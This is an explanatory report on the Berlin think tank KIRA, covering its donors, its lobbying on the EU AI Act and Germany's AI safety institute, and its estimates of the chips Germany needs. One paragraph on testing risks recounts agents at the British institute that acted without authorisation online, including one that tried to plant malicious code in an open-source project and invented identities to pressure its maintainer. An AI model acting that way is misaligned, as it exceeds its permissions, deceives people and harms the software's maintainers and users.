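# The KIRA Center and Germany's AI safety community

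## What is the KIRA Center, and what did it want from the EU AI Act?

The KIRA Center is a small think tank in Berlin that works on policy for advanced artificial intelligence. The name stands for *Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen*, or centre for AI risks and impacts. KIRA started in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence. It first campaigned for the law to cover the most versatile AI models.

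The Act's term for these models is general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. A developer trains such a model once on a very large amount of data, and other firms then build products on it. In 2023, most people in the debate used "foundation models" to mean much the same thing. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so a model can lose that status within a year as more capable ones appear.

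Some of the risks that concern KIRA come from misuse. *Governing General Purpose AI*, a study by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, another Berlin think tank, gives examples such as models that make the knowledge needed for biological weapons easier to get, and models that help with surveillance or disinformation. The study also covers slower effects on society, such as economic power gathering in the few companies able to build these models. Another risk is loss of control, which starts with AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser and carry out tasks by themselves. People have less control over what such agents do, according to experts cited in *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, a notice from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). In the most extreme case, a system pursues an aim nobody intended and its operators can no longer stop it.

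The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law. The requirements depend on what a system is for, so they are strict for software that sorts job applications and minimal for a spam filter. General-purpose models have no specific purpose, so they do not fit naturally into such a law.

### People and money

Much of what outsiders can check about KIRA comes from the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's public register, where organisations that lobby parliament or the federal government disclose their aims, staff, spending and donors. *Kira* (2026), the register entry of 30 June 2026, lists KIRA as a *gemeinnützige Unternehmergesellschaft*, a German charitable limited company that can be set up with almost no capital. KIRA describes its purpose there as helping politicians and the public understand modern AI, bringing science, politics, business and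 civil society into conversation, and working towards advanced AI that is useful, safe and fair.

Daniel Privitera founded the centre and runs it, according to his speaker's profile, AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera*. In late 2023 he was also a doctoral candidate at Oxford, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The June 2026 register entry names two other people who lobby for KIRA, Anton Leicht and Philip Fox. Leicht worked for a member of the Bundestag until December 2022. Fox has a doctorate in philosophy from Humboldt University, according to Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox*. The register covers only those who lobby, so KIRA may employ others.

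The figures below come from that entry and two older Lobbyregister entries, *Kira* (2025) and *Kira* (2024). KIRA reports amounts in €10,000 bands and names only donors who gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the year's total.

| Period | Donations | Lobbying costs | Lobbying staff (full-time equivalents) | Main donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2023 | €70,001–80,000 | €20,001–30,000 | 2.00 | GTR Foundation (€30,001–40,000), Reinhard Wiesemann (€10,001–20,000) |
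| 2024 | €140,001–150,000 | €40,001–50,000 | 1.20 | Reinhard Wiesemann (€50,001–60,000), Joel Richard (€40,001–50,000), GTR Foundation (€30,001–40,000) |
| 2025 | €170,001–180,000 | €110,001–120,000 | 2.25 | GTR Foundation (€110,001–120,000), Reinhard Wiesemann (€30,001–40,000), Mercator Stiftung (€10,001–20,000) |

KIRA reported no public grants above €10,000 and no membership fees in any of these periods. For 2023 and 2024 it also listed income from commercial activity. Lobbying has become a much larger part of its work, with costs rising from about a third of donations in 2024 to about two thirds in 2025. The staff figure for 2023 looks odd. Two full-time lobbyists on at most €30,000 over ten months would have cost at most €1,500 a month each, so either they were paid very little or KIRA counted people regardless of their hours.

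The GTR Foundation donated to KIRA in all three periods and supplied around two thirds of all donations in 2025. The register entries contain its name, the amounts and a stock phrase about KIRA's charitable purpose, but not who is behind the foundation or what else it funds. This gap in the public record matters because KIRA relies so heavily on one donor.

The sums are tiny by the standards of technology lobbying. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) cites an estimate by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry spends more than €97 million a year lobbying the EU institutions. That is more than three thousand times KIRA's declared costs for 2023, though an entire industry and a single think tank are not directly comparable.

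### The dispute of autumn 2023

By October 2023 the Act was in trilogue, the closed talks in which the European Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission settle a final text. ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, long after the Commission wrote its draft, and the negotiators were trying to fit the models behind it into the law. Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed tiered rules. According to Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the stricter rules would have required developers of "high-impact" models to let testers attack the model to find weaknesses before release and to admit outside auditors afterwards. Spain's text also covered general-purpose AI that a provider licenses to other firms for risky purposes. The provider would have had to name the possible high-risk uses and give the other firm the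 information it needed to comply, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023), an account of the talks by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

On 9 November, several governments opposed this plan in a technical committee of the Council, speaking against any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because, as Taylor Wessing put it, there was nothing left to discuss. Germany, France and Italy then set out their alternative in a joint paper. According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, they reasoned that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology, so the Act should regulate applications and leave the models to codes of conduct.

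The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". Bareis asked how a rule can be mandatory when nobody enforces it. That is hard to answer, but he left out a qualification. According to a Euractiv report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*, the paper proposed no sanctions *at first*, which left room to add them later. The largest developers would still have started under rules they wrote themselves.

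Most observers attributed Berlin's position to Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that was building its own foundation model. Fortune (2023) described the German government as an enthusiastic champion of the firm, and the French start-up Mistral played a similar role in Paris. Both companies feared excessive regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. But the industry's arguments do not depend on anyone's motives. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, whom Willison quotes on his blog, compared a foundation model to the programming language C, arguing that the law bans malware written in C but does not ban C itself. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, added that a model's provider cannot foresee everything that others will build on it, and objected to size as the test for stricter rules because size does not measure risk.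 DigitalEurope (2023), the European industry association, complained similarly in a joint letter on 23 November that nobody can measure whether a model is "high-impact".

Mensch's analogy is weaker than the point about measurement, which the final law never fully resolved. A programming language does nothing until somebody writes a program in it, whereas a trained model will answer a question about pathogens or write working code on request. Companies such as OpenAI also sell access to their models directly. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, made this point in *Protect the EU AI Act* in reply to the claim that lawmakers never regulate other products at this level.

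Privitera publicly joined the debate on 24 November, when Visser (2023), in *AI Act*, interviewed him for the German news service Table.Media. He proposed limiting strict rules to the strongest AI models and argued that letting US developers write their own rules would harm Europe. This turned the national-champion argument against an exemption, because the leading models of 2023 were American. An exemption meant to shelter Aleph Alpha and Mistral would have helped OpenAI and Google most, while strict rules for only the strongest models would have spared smaller European developers much of the burden. His proposal was also milder than Parliament's position at the time, which put obligations on every developer of a foundation model.

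The negotiators' talks on 27 November still ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Digital Watch reported that the Commission had proposed a compromise, but Parliament would accept codes of practice only as a supplement to binding transparency rules for all foundation models.

Atomium, a European science and media organisation, appealed to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz in a letter of 26 November, according to Euronews (2023). Two days later a group of AI experts wrote to the German government alone. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, they argued that only the developer of a model knows its training data, safeguards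 and likely weak points, so only the developer can deal with risks that arise there. If the law exempted developers, they said, liability and compliance costs would fall on the small and medium-sized firms that build on the model, which can least afford them. This argument was as much about economics as safety, so it addressed the German government's economic concerns.

The evidence does not show that KIRA was involved in the second letter, although the Berlin think tank was making a closely related case to the same government in the same week. The letter had its own website, foundation-models.eu, and Jascha Bareis asked colleagues on a mailing list of internet researchers to sign it there. Neither he nor Computable's reporter named an organiser or mentioned KIRA.

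By 30 November, Germany's data protection authorities had also opposed self-regulation, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The same day, the German AI Association (2023), which represents AI companies, welcomed the search for a compromise between the three governments and Parliament. On 7 December, during the last round of talks, the law professor Philipp Hacker said at a Science Media Center (2023) press briefing that two tiers were very likely and that the rules for all models would be relatively harmless. The negotiators reached a deal the following night.

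The deal still needed the member states' approval, and the German coalition was divided over it. In late January 2024 the Social Democrats and the Greens supported the text while the liberal FDP opposed it, especially Volker Wissing's digital ministry, according to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024). Wissing gave way a day later, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024), so Germany could vote yes. Germany could not have blocked the Act alone, because a blocking minority requires at least four states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population. It could have done so with France, Italy and any fourth country. The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February, which ended fears that the three governments might block it, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

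### KIRA's requests and the final text

According to its own account of the campaign, the Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2024), KIRA wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI as well as narrow systems such as driver assistance. It also wanted binding rules, such as duties of transparency and evaluation, and wanted providers, not only the users of their models, to be responsible for meeting these duties. Once the December deal contained such duties, KIRA wanted the German government to vote for it in the Council.

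The final Act matches this list closely. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give the firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their providers must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and evaluate them, including through simulated attacks. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act therefore requires transparency from providers in general and evaluation of the most capable models, the same division as in the headline of Privitera's interview.

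What counts as strongest? The Act presumes that a model falls into the upper tier if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to

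6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

and stays just under the line. With 120 billion parameters it would cross it. The threshold is easy to check and hard to argue with, but it measures size, exactly what Bitkom had said does not measure risk. The legislators answered that objection only in part. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can place a smaller model in the upper tier on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users.

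KIRA argued in public for what became law and says it lobbied the German government to accept it, but nothing on record shows that any minister or official changed course because of it. The close match between its requests and the result is not evidence of influence, because Parliament, one of the EU's two legislators, had already adopted duties for foundation models in June 2023. The tiered proposal was under discussion in October, weeks before Privitera's interview. In Berlin, two of the three governing parties supported the deal anyway, and data protection authorities and prominent scientists had also pressed the government over the same models. KIRA first joined the lobby register on 2 January 2024, after the December deal. Its April 2024 entry described the campaign as seeking binding rules but did not mention the Council vote; the appeal to approve the deal appears in the December 2025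 version. KIRA attached no position paper on the AI Act, though it did attach papers for its later projects.

### The safety report and the Code of Practice

Privitera continued to work on the rules after the vote, and his role in this later work is easier to establish. He was a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned in 2023 and whose first full edition appeared in January 2025, before the AI summit in Paris, as DFKI recounts. The report, written by an international team under Yoshua Bengio, summarises what researchers know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Fox is also a co-author, so two of KIRA's three registered lobbyists worked on it. That is unusual for such a small organisation, though the report makes no policy recommendations.

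Privitera worked more directly on the rules as a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, the EU document that sets out how providers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the Act. The law requires providers to assess systemic risk but gives little detail on how, so independent experts wrote the Code to provide it. The safety chapter covers only the upper tier of the strongest models, which is the part of the law he had argued for in 2023.

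In March 2025 members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission that the third draft of the Code presented as voluntary some tests that the Act makes mandatory, including tests for large-scale discrimination and disinformation, as Fortune (2025) reported. Technology companies said that the Code was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, and in April the American government formally objected, according to PYMNTS. The final version came out in July 2025, about two months late. Every company that signs the safety chapter must examine four risks, which do not include discrimination: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Privitera helped to steer the text as a vice-chair,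 but hundreds of participants commented on it, so no one can tell from the final version how much he personally contributed.

The duties for general-purpose AI have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining providers a year later, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, not national authorities, so Germany's implementing law matters less here. The German cabinet adopted that bill on 11 February 2026, according to the Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2025), an entry by the appliedAI Institute for Europe. A draft from autumn 2025 had named the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, as the central authority, as speakers discussed in Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. In 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed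 looser rules for AI in machinery and manufacturing, and Social Democrats in his coalition urged German members of the European Parliament to resist, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*. That dispute concerns industrial uses of AI, not the foundation models that divided governments in 2023. Aleph Alpha, whose prospects weighed heavily in the 2023 dispute, has since turned from foundation models to customised applications for companies and public agencies, as DW reported, after its own model failed to impress.

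## What has KIRA asked of the German government since 2024, and what did it get?

Since the AI Act passed, KIRA has made two large requests of the German government. It wants a state institute that studies the most capable AI models and far more computing capacity in Germany. The government founded an institute in 2026, although it built its first unit partly from an agency that KIRA wanted to keep at a distance. The request for computing capacity is harder to judge, because KIRA's estimate of what Germany needs depends heavily on a doubtful starting figure.

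### The case for an institute

An AI safety institute is a state body that studies and tests advanced AI models and advises the government. Britain founded the first in 2023. In *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, Privitera and Leicht (2024) complained that other countries were setting up such bodies and hiring top technical staff, while Germany showed far too little of the same determination. They saw the matter as urgent partly because implementation of the AI Act was approaching.

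By March 2025 KIRA's argument was mainly about national security. *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht, 2025) describes a race between the United States and China in which Germany is "not even in the stadium". Both powers expect AI to become central to the economy within a few years and treat it as a technology with military uses. Germany cannot count on a place in American plans. Fox and Leicht cite a report from the Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, which proposed a coalition of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

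The British and American institutes test leading models before release, but if Germany relied on them, it would have to trust them to share their findings in time, and they may be reluctant when a finding affects their national interests. Even if they did share it, Germany would need somebody in Berlin who can assess the information and act on it. The EU's AI Office cannot take on this role because it has no mandate for national security. It is also a regulator, and Fox and Leicht expect AI companies to cooperate more openly with a body that only gives advice.

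They wanted to limit the institute to three tasks: spotting new AI trends and their political consequences early, advising the government on AI and national security, and researching AI-enabled threats. It would not write rules, and it would leave AI's general effects on society to others. They gave Britain's spending, which they put at about €60 million a year, as a benchmark for the budget.

For the legal form, they proposed a federally owned GmbH (limited company) modelled on SPRIND, a federal company that funds high-risk innovation. The choice matters mostly because of pay. A German budget rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. SPRIND has its own statute, which lets it make exceptions to this rule for compelling reasons and carry part of its federal money over into later years. *Germany Establishes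 an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a GmbH does not get these freedoms automatically. Parliament would have to legislate for them.

On 17 March 2025, KIRA sent the paper to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries for digital affairs and the economy, according to the Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In the June 2026 version of that entry, KIRA also asks for an exemption from the pay rule and, in the longer term, access to classified material.

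### How Germany founded the DE-AISI

On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council decided to set up the DE-AISI, Germany's AI safety and security institute. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which includes ministers and the heads of security agencies. The institute's job is to pool the government's capacity to analyse modern AI models and their risks, and to work with its counterparts abroad, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

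The DE-AISI started as a "virtual" institution, with a first unit that the government formed from two existing agencies. The federal cybersecurity office (BSI) covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) covers safety. A spokesperson for the digital ministry said in early August that this unit was already working and in contact with the French and British institutes and the AI Office.

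dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported that the formal announcement followed on 31 August, without a photo call. The digital and interior ministries set up the institute jointly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). Its motto is that AI must remain controllable, according to heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026).

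Much of the rest is undecided. The digital ministry plans a second phase with more capacity and a wider range of topics, including the opportunities that AI offers Germany. In July the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure. The institute is certain to be in Berlin only for the first phase. Saarland, which had offered to cover the institute's rent for a time, intends to bid again to host it.

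The table compares KIRA's requests with the position in autumn 2026, as Pralle and colleagues describe it.

| KIRA's request | Position in autumn 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A German institute on the foreign model | Founded in June, at work by August | Met |
| Advice and research, no regulatory power | The BSI describes the institute as non-regulatory | Met |
| A place in the international network | Joint statements with Britain and France point that way | Probably on the way |
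| A narrow focus on national security | Cybersecurity first, a broader remit announced | Undecided |
| A clear division from the Network Agency | The agency supplies part of the first unit | Unmet so far |
| A federally owned GmbH | No decision on the legal form | Undecided |
| Exemption from the pay rule | Depends on the legal form and on legislation | Undecided |
| Access to classified material | No arrangement announced | Undecided |
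| About €60 million a year | Outside proposals of €60 million to at least €75 million | Undecided |

The unmet request matters because the Network Agency is now the central German authority for enforcing the AI Act, and the BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security. If a developer voluntarily shows the DE-AISI a weakness in an unreleased model, the Network Agency could use that information to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. A company that foresees this may prefer to share nothing. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should give the two agencies only general findings that don't identify any developer. That would achieve much of what KIRA wanted even if the agencies stay involved.

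The government had a practical reason to start with the two agencies, which already employed people it could use. France similarly combined four existing organisations without creating a new legal entity. Germany's arrangement will matter more if it lasts beyond the first phase.

### How much credit KIRA deserves

KIRA made its request early and in detail, and sent its paper directly to the Chancellery and the relevant ministries. But Germany had already committed to supporting AI safety institutes before KIRA published anything on the subject, in a statement it signed with nine other countries and the EU at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Pralle and colleagues treat the 2026 decision as fulfilling that commitment. Fox and Leicht cited the commitment themselves, noting that Germany and Italy were the only signatories still outside the international network.

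Well-known AI researchers in Germany also called for an institute in an open letter published shortly before KIRA's paper. They complained that the country lacked a coordinated approach while a "second wave" of institutes was forming abroad. Another group of researchers proposed a broader design in October 2025.

None of this explains why the government acted in June 2026, after two years of delay. A more likely trigger is Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the idea of an institute gained wider attention in Germany during a debate over whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system. This fits the government's stated aim of assessing how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany, reported in The Decoder's *Germany's National Security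 Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

OpenAI has also lobbied for a German institute, but the Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026) dates OpenAI's entry to 5 August 2026, two months after the decision. The lobbying is therefore more likely to affect the institute's design than to have caused its founding.

Bitkom (2026) makes almost the same requests as KIRA, calling for the institute to be a federal GmbH, exempt from the pay rule and eventually given access to classified material. KIRA proposed the GmbH more than a year earlier, but if the government now chooses that form, it will also have heard the idea from a far larger lobby. KIRA probably helped keep the institute on the agenda, but the evidence does not support crediting KIRA with the decision.

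### Objections to the design

Most public criticism concerns what the institute should do, and few people have objected to its existence. Bitkom favours a narrow mandate to research the dangers of frontier models. According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want the institute to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as employment, healthcare and policing. KIRA sides with Bitkom. A narrow remit makes it easier for a small staff to build real expertise, and it reassures companies that the institute will not start regulating them. But it would leave other bodies to handle many of the harms people already face at work or in dealings with the state.

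Wählisch, who teaches international relations at the University of Birmingham, doubts that research alone will change much. The British institute can find a dangerous ability in a model but cannot make the company delay its release. It also depends on the companies for access, so it could lose the chance to run the next test if it criticizes them harshly. This is a serious problem for KIRA's design, because the institute is supposed to win the companies' trust by having no power over them, which also leaves it unable to respond when they ignore it. Wählisch wants Germany to settle in advance which authority must act on a serious finding. That seems compatible with KIRA's plan, but it requires the kind of link to regulators that makes companies nervous.

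Testing AI agents can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at the British institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute disclosed the incident itself and set out to change its procedures. A new German institute with borrowed staff would need strict controls before running similar tests.

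The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed the institute but asked for a close connection between research and practice.

### How many chips does Germany need?

KIRA's other large request concerns data centres. In *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025) estimate that Germany has less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and expect this share to fall sharply. Monika Schnitzer, an economist at the University of Munich, chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, so her name gave the study weight beyond AI policy circles.

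The study measures capacity in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Jupiter, the German supercomputer in Jülich, has about 24,000, while the American company xAI's Colossus had about 275,000 in 2025. The projects known at the time would have raised German capacity to at most 225,000 within two or three years.

How many chips Germany needs depends on what it wants to do. Training a model requires chips, and so does using it to answer questions, which engineers call inference. The paper sets out three strategies for the end of 2028.

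| Ambition | Purpose | H100 equivalents | Power | Share of world capacity | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Run foreign models in key sectors | 850,000 | 0.8 GW | 0.4% | Low tens of billions of euros |
| Medium | Run foreign models throughout the economy and the state | 3.4 million | 3.4 GW | 1.5% | Mid tens of billions |
| High | Also train German frontier models | 6 million | 5.9 GW | 2.7% | Low hundreds of billions |

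Whatever the government chooses, the authors want at least 200,000 H100 equivalents in "sovereign" data centres by 2028, for uses such as power grids and confidential industrial data. They count a centre as sovereign if it is in Germany or elsewhere in the EU and has a European operator, even if the chips are American. They admit that the exact need is hard to determine, and their technical appendix contains no calculation for the 200,000, so the figure is better read as a political target than as an estimate.

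The other figures do have a calculation behind them. For the low strategy, the authors begin with 1.6 gigawatts of German capacity in 2025, a figure from the consultancy Deloitte. They let it grow by 27 percent a year, a rate from a model that McKinsey built for the British government:

1.6 GW × 1.27^4 ≈ 4.2 GW

They then convert power into chips, assuming that operators will mainly install Nvidia's B200. Each B200 draws 1,000 watts. A factor of 2.03 covers the other hardware, and a factor of 1.1 covers cooling and other overheads of the building:

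4.2 GW ÷ (1,000 W × 2.03 × 1.1) ≈ 1.9 million B200 chips

One B200 has the computing power of about 2.27 H100s, so total demand is roughly 4.3 million H100 equivalents. The low strategy meets 20 percent of this, or about 850,000, domestically, and the medium strategy meets 80 percent.

The arithmetic works only with four years of growth. The September draft of *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer, 2025) cites Deloitte's forecast, which counts five years from 2025 to 2030. Counted that way, there are three years of growth from 2025 to 2028, and demand in 2028 would be about 3.3 gigawatts.

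The starting value is a bigger problem. According to a footnote in Fox and colleagues, the 1.6 gigawatts is the capacity of large data centres that are in principle suitable for AI. Far less of that capacity actually runs AI. Bitkom's *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025) puts the capacity of all German data centres at 2.98 gigawatts and the AI share at about 15 percent, or roughly 0.45 gigawatts. With that starting value and everything else unchanged, the low strategy would need about 240,000 H100 equivalents. The projects already announced would nearly cover that, so the study's warning that they fall far short of even the lowest ambition would be much weaker.

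This does not prove that the authors' total is too high. German companies also rent computing power abroad, which Bitkom's figure for domestic centres leaves out. Growth of 27 percent a year may also be too low, since the authors expect world capacity to more than double annually. Their range for the high strategy is wide, from 2.5 to 9.5 million depending on the assumptions about training and inference, and the headline figure of 6 million is the midpoint.

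Bitkom expects the AI share to reach about 40 percent by 2030. Even if total German capacity doubled by then, AI capacity would be about 2.4 gigawatts, a gigawatt less than the medium strategy requires by 2028. KIRA would expect a gap, because Bitkom is forecasting what companies will build while KIRA is estimating what the country needs. The gap also shows how far the government would have to push the market.

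Julia Hess argued for a slower build-up in a May 2025 guest article, whose headline said that one gigafactory was enough for now. A gigafactory is an EU-backed AI data centre with about 100,000 advanced chips. Fox and colleagues cite her for a cost of €6–8 billion, above the EU's estimate of €3–5 billion, but do not discuss her case for restraint. They consider the risk of oversupply low. Elsewhere in the study, however, they give a good reason to build in stages when they warn that Germany could end up with expensive, underused data centres if it lacks the capital, talent and companies to use them.

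The authors also want the capacity in about three years, but a new data centre in Germany can wait up to seven for a grid connection, according to International Energy Agency figures they cite. They propose, among other things, special zones where a project counts as approved unless the authority objects within three to six months, and data centres with their own power stations. They also want the Chancellery to coordinate the work, as it did for the gas terminals Germany built quickly during the 2022 energy crisis.

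KIRA submitted the September draft to the digital ministry's consultation on a national data centre strategy, which the government issued in March 2026. The submission gave the relevant officials KIRA's figures, but that alone doesn't show that they used them.

### Can KIRA want both more chips and more caution?

Fox has worked on the International AI Safety Report, the proposal for an institute and the data centre study, and in 2026 he co-wrote the scenario *Europe 2031*. Readers may fairly ask whether warnings about advanced AI are consistent with a call for millions of chips.

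They mostly do for the low and medium strategies. Germany would use the chips mainly to run models that foreign companies train anyway, and its share of world capacity would be too small to set the pace of development. A country with its own data centres can also protect sensitive data better and has more bargaining power when others write the rules. Computing power is also useful for safety work, and Pralle and colleagues list priority access to it among the British institute's advantages.

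The high strategy, by contrast, would have Germany join the race to build the models that KIRA wants governments to watch. By the study's estimate, a frontier training run at the end of 2028 will take at least 1.5 × 10^28 operations, 1,500 times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Supporters can reply that the race will go on without Germany, and that a German model would at least follow German safety standards, as the study envisages. But every country that joins can make the same argument, and each new competitor makes it harder for the others to slow down.

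The study calls for strong protection against sabotage and model theft, and it mentions the possibility of an AI that improves itself until it surpasses humans in every cognitive respect. Yet its comparison of strategies lists "growth and sovereignty" as the outcome of the high strategy even in the most extreme scenario, with no entry for loss of control. Its conditions for success cover money, electricity, permits and political will, but they don't include a safety test that a German frontier model would have to pass before training continued. That omission is surprising for an organisation with KIRA's purpose.

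## Which groups work on AI safety in Germany, and what do they do?

Most AI safety groups in Germany try to bring people into the field. They organise talks, hackathons and research projects, mainly for students and young professionals. Few of them lobby, but PauseAI and ControlAI do. Both joined the lobby register in January 2026, and both want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This goes well beyond anything KIRA has asked for. Many organisers have ties to effective altruism.

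### Effective altruism and its German groups

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its followers compare problems by how many lives are at stake, how much extra effort would help and how few people already work on them. AI risk ranks highly by these criteria. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also rule out all future generations, so even a small chance of it deserves a lot of attention, and for years hardly anyone worked on it. The weak point is that nobody can measure how far a discussion group in Aachen, for example, has lowered the risk from AI, whereas a charity that hands out malaria nets can count nets and deaths.

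Members from all over Germany founded the national effective altruism association at a retreat in Cologne on 5 October 2019. NEAD's *Announcing the launch of the German Effective Altruism Network* gives the association's main aim as making the movement more professional. Now called Effektiver Altruismus Deutschland (Effective Altruism Germany), the association describes itself as the central point of contact for the German community and provides coordination, programmes and professional services. It also offers an introductory course, which Stainer (2025), in *You (yes, you!) can do a lot of good in the world*, recommends to people who wonder what they could personally do.

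Local groups work in cities, at universities or both. Effective Altruism Ulm, a city and university group, discusses AI safety alongside global health, animal welfare and climate change. Some of the largest known effective altruism grants in Germany have supported causes other than AI. Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform that focuses on global health, climate and animals, had received nearly $250,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. In November 2022, the American funder Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2.12 million for the platform.

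The effective altruism movement is still small. Von Schnurbein, in *Effektiver Altruismus als philosophische Ethik und soziale Bewegung*, cites an estimate that Germans gave about €11.3 million according to the movement's criteria, roughly 0.1% of the €11.7 billion donation market. That total covers all of the movement's causes.

### AI Safety Berlin

AI Safety Berlin is a network of people who work in research, policy or "field building", the community's term for recruiting and training others. It holds evening meetups that are open to beginners. The schedule for one in Friedrichshain in April 2025 included a talk, then a round in which anyone could make an announcement or pitch an idea, then open discussion. The speaker covered deliberate misuse of AI, systems whose goals do not match human values, and a gradual loss of human influence over important institutions, which could happen even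 if each decision along the way looked sensible. The listing for another meetup, *AI Safety Meetup*, shows 43 attendees.

The network also organises shared workdays. It held some at a coworking space called Machwerk and paid for the desks, according to AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Machwerk*. Later it rented desks at the Cambridge Innovation Center, next to the Berlin site of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on new technologies.

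The announcement for one of these days, AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI*, shows what a newcomer would find. A host meets people in the lobby at ten for a free desk or at one for lunch. Guests can introduce themselves before the meal, which costs about €10 unless they bring their own. The hosts suggest skimming some introductory reading but do not require it, and they offer to answer questions and introduce newcomers to other members. A talk follows at two, given that day by Ben Balde, who lobbies for ControlAI. The announcement showed 32 people as going.

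In 2026 the network drew a much larger crowd for an evening on *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's decline in the age of AI that KIRA's Philip Fox co-wrote. AI Safety Berlin's *Getting European AI Right* lists 206 attendees. That figure may include people who registered but did not come, though the hosts had planned for about 200. Students from the Hertie AI Policy Initiative, a discussion and research platform at the Hertie School in Berlin, co-hosted the evening. The organisers told guests to read at least the ten-minute summary beforehand. Fox and a co-author, Maximilian Negele, took questions for 45 minutes, and the guests then split into small groups with people who work in AI safety and policy.

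The two attendance figures are a poor measure of interest in AI safety. The larger event had well-known authors and a scenario the press had covered widely. Its subject, Europe's place in the world, also attracts people who have never thought about the risk of losing control of AI.

### Student groups and SAIGE

AI Safety Saarland, run by students at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, is one of the best-documented groups. For its opening event, it invited Jan Kirchner, a researcher at Anthropic, to explain the main problems in building safe systems. In November 2025 the group provided a local site for a weekend hackathon where participants built open-source prototypes of defensive technology (AI Safety Saarland, *AI Security Hackathon*, 2025). Participants needed technical skills but no background in biosecurity or cybersecurity.

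The programme for the group's *Semester Kickoff* on 16 April 2026 combined talks with a panel discussion. One speaker, Adam Dziedzic, studies privacy and robustness in AI models at CISPA, a research centre for information security. The panel's questions included whether keeping a human in the loop is "just safety theater" and whether the AI Act helps or hurts real safety work.

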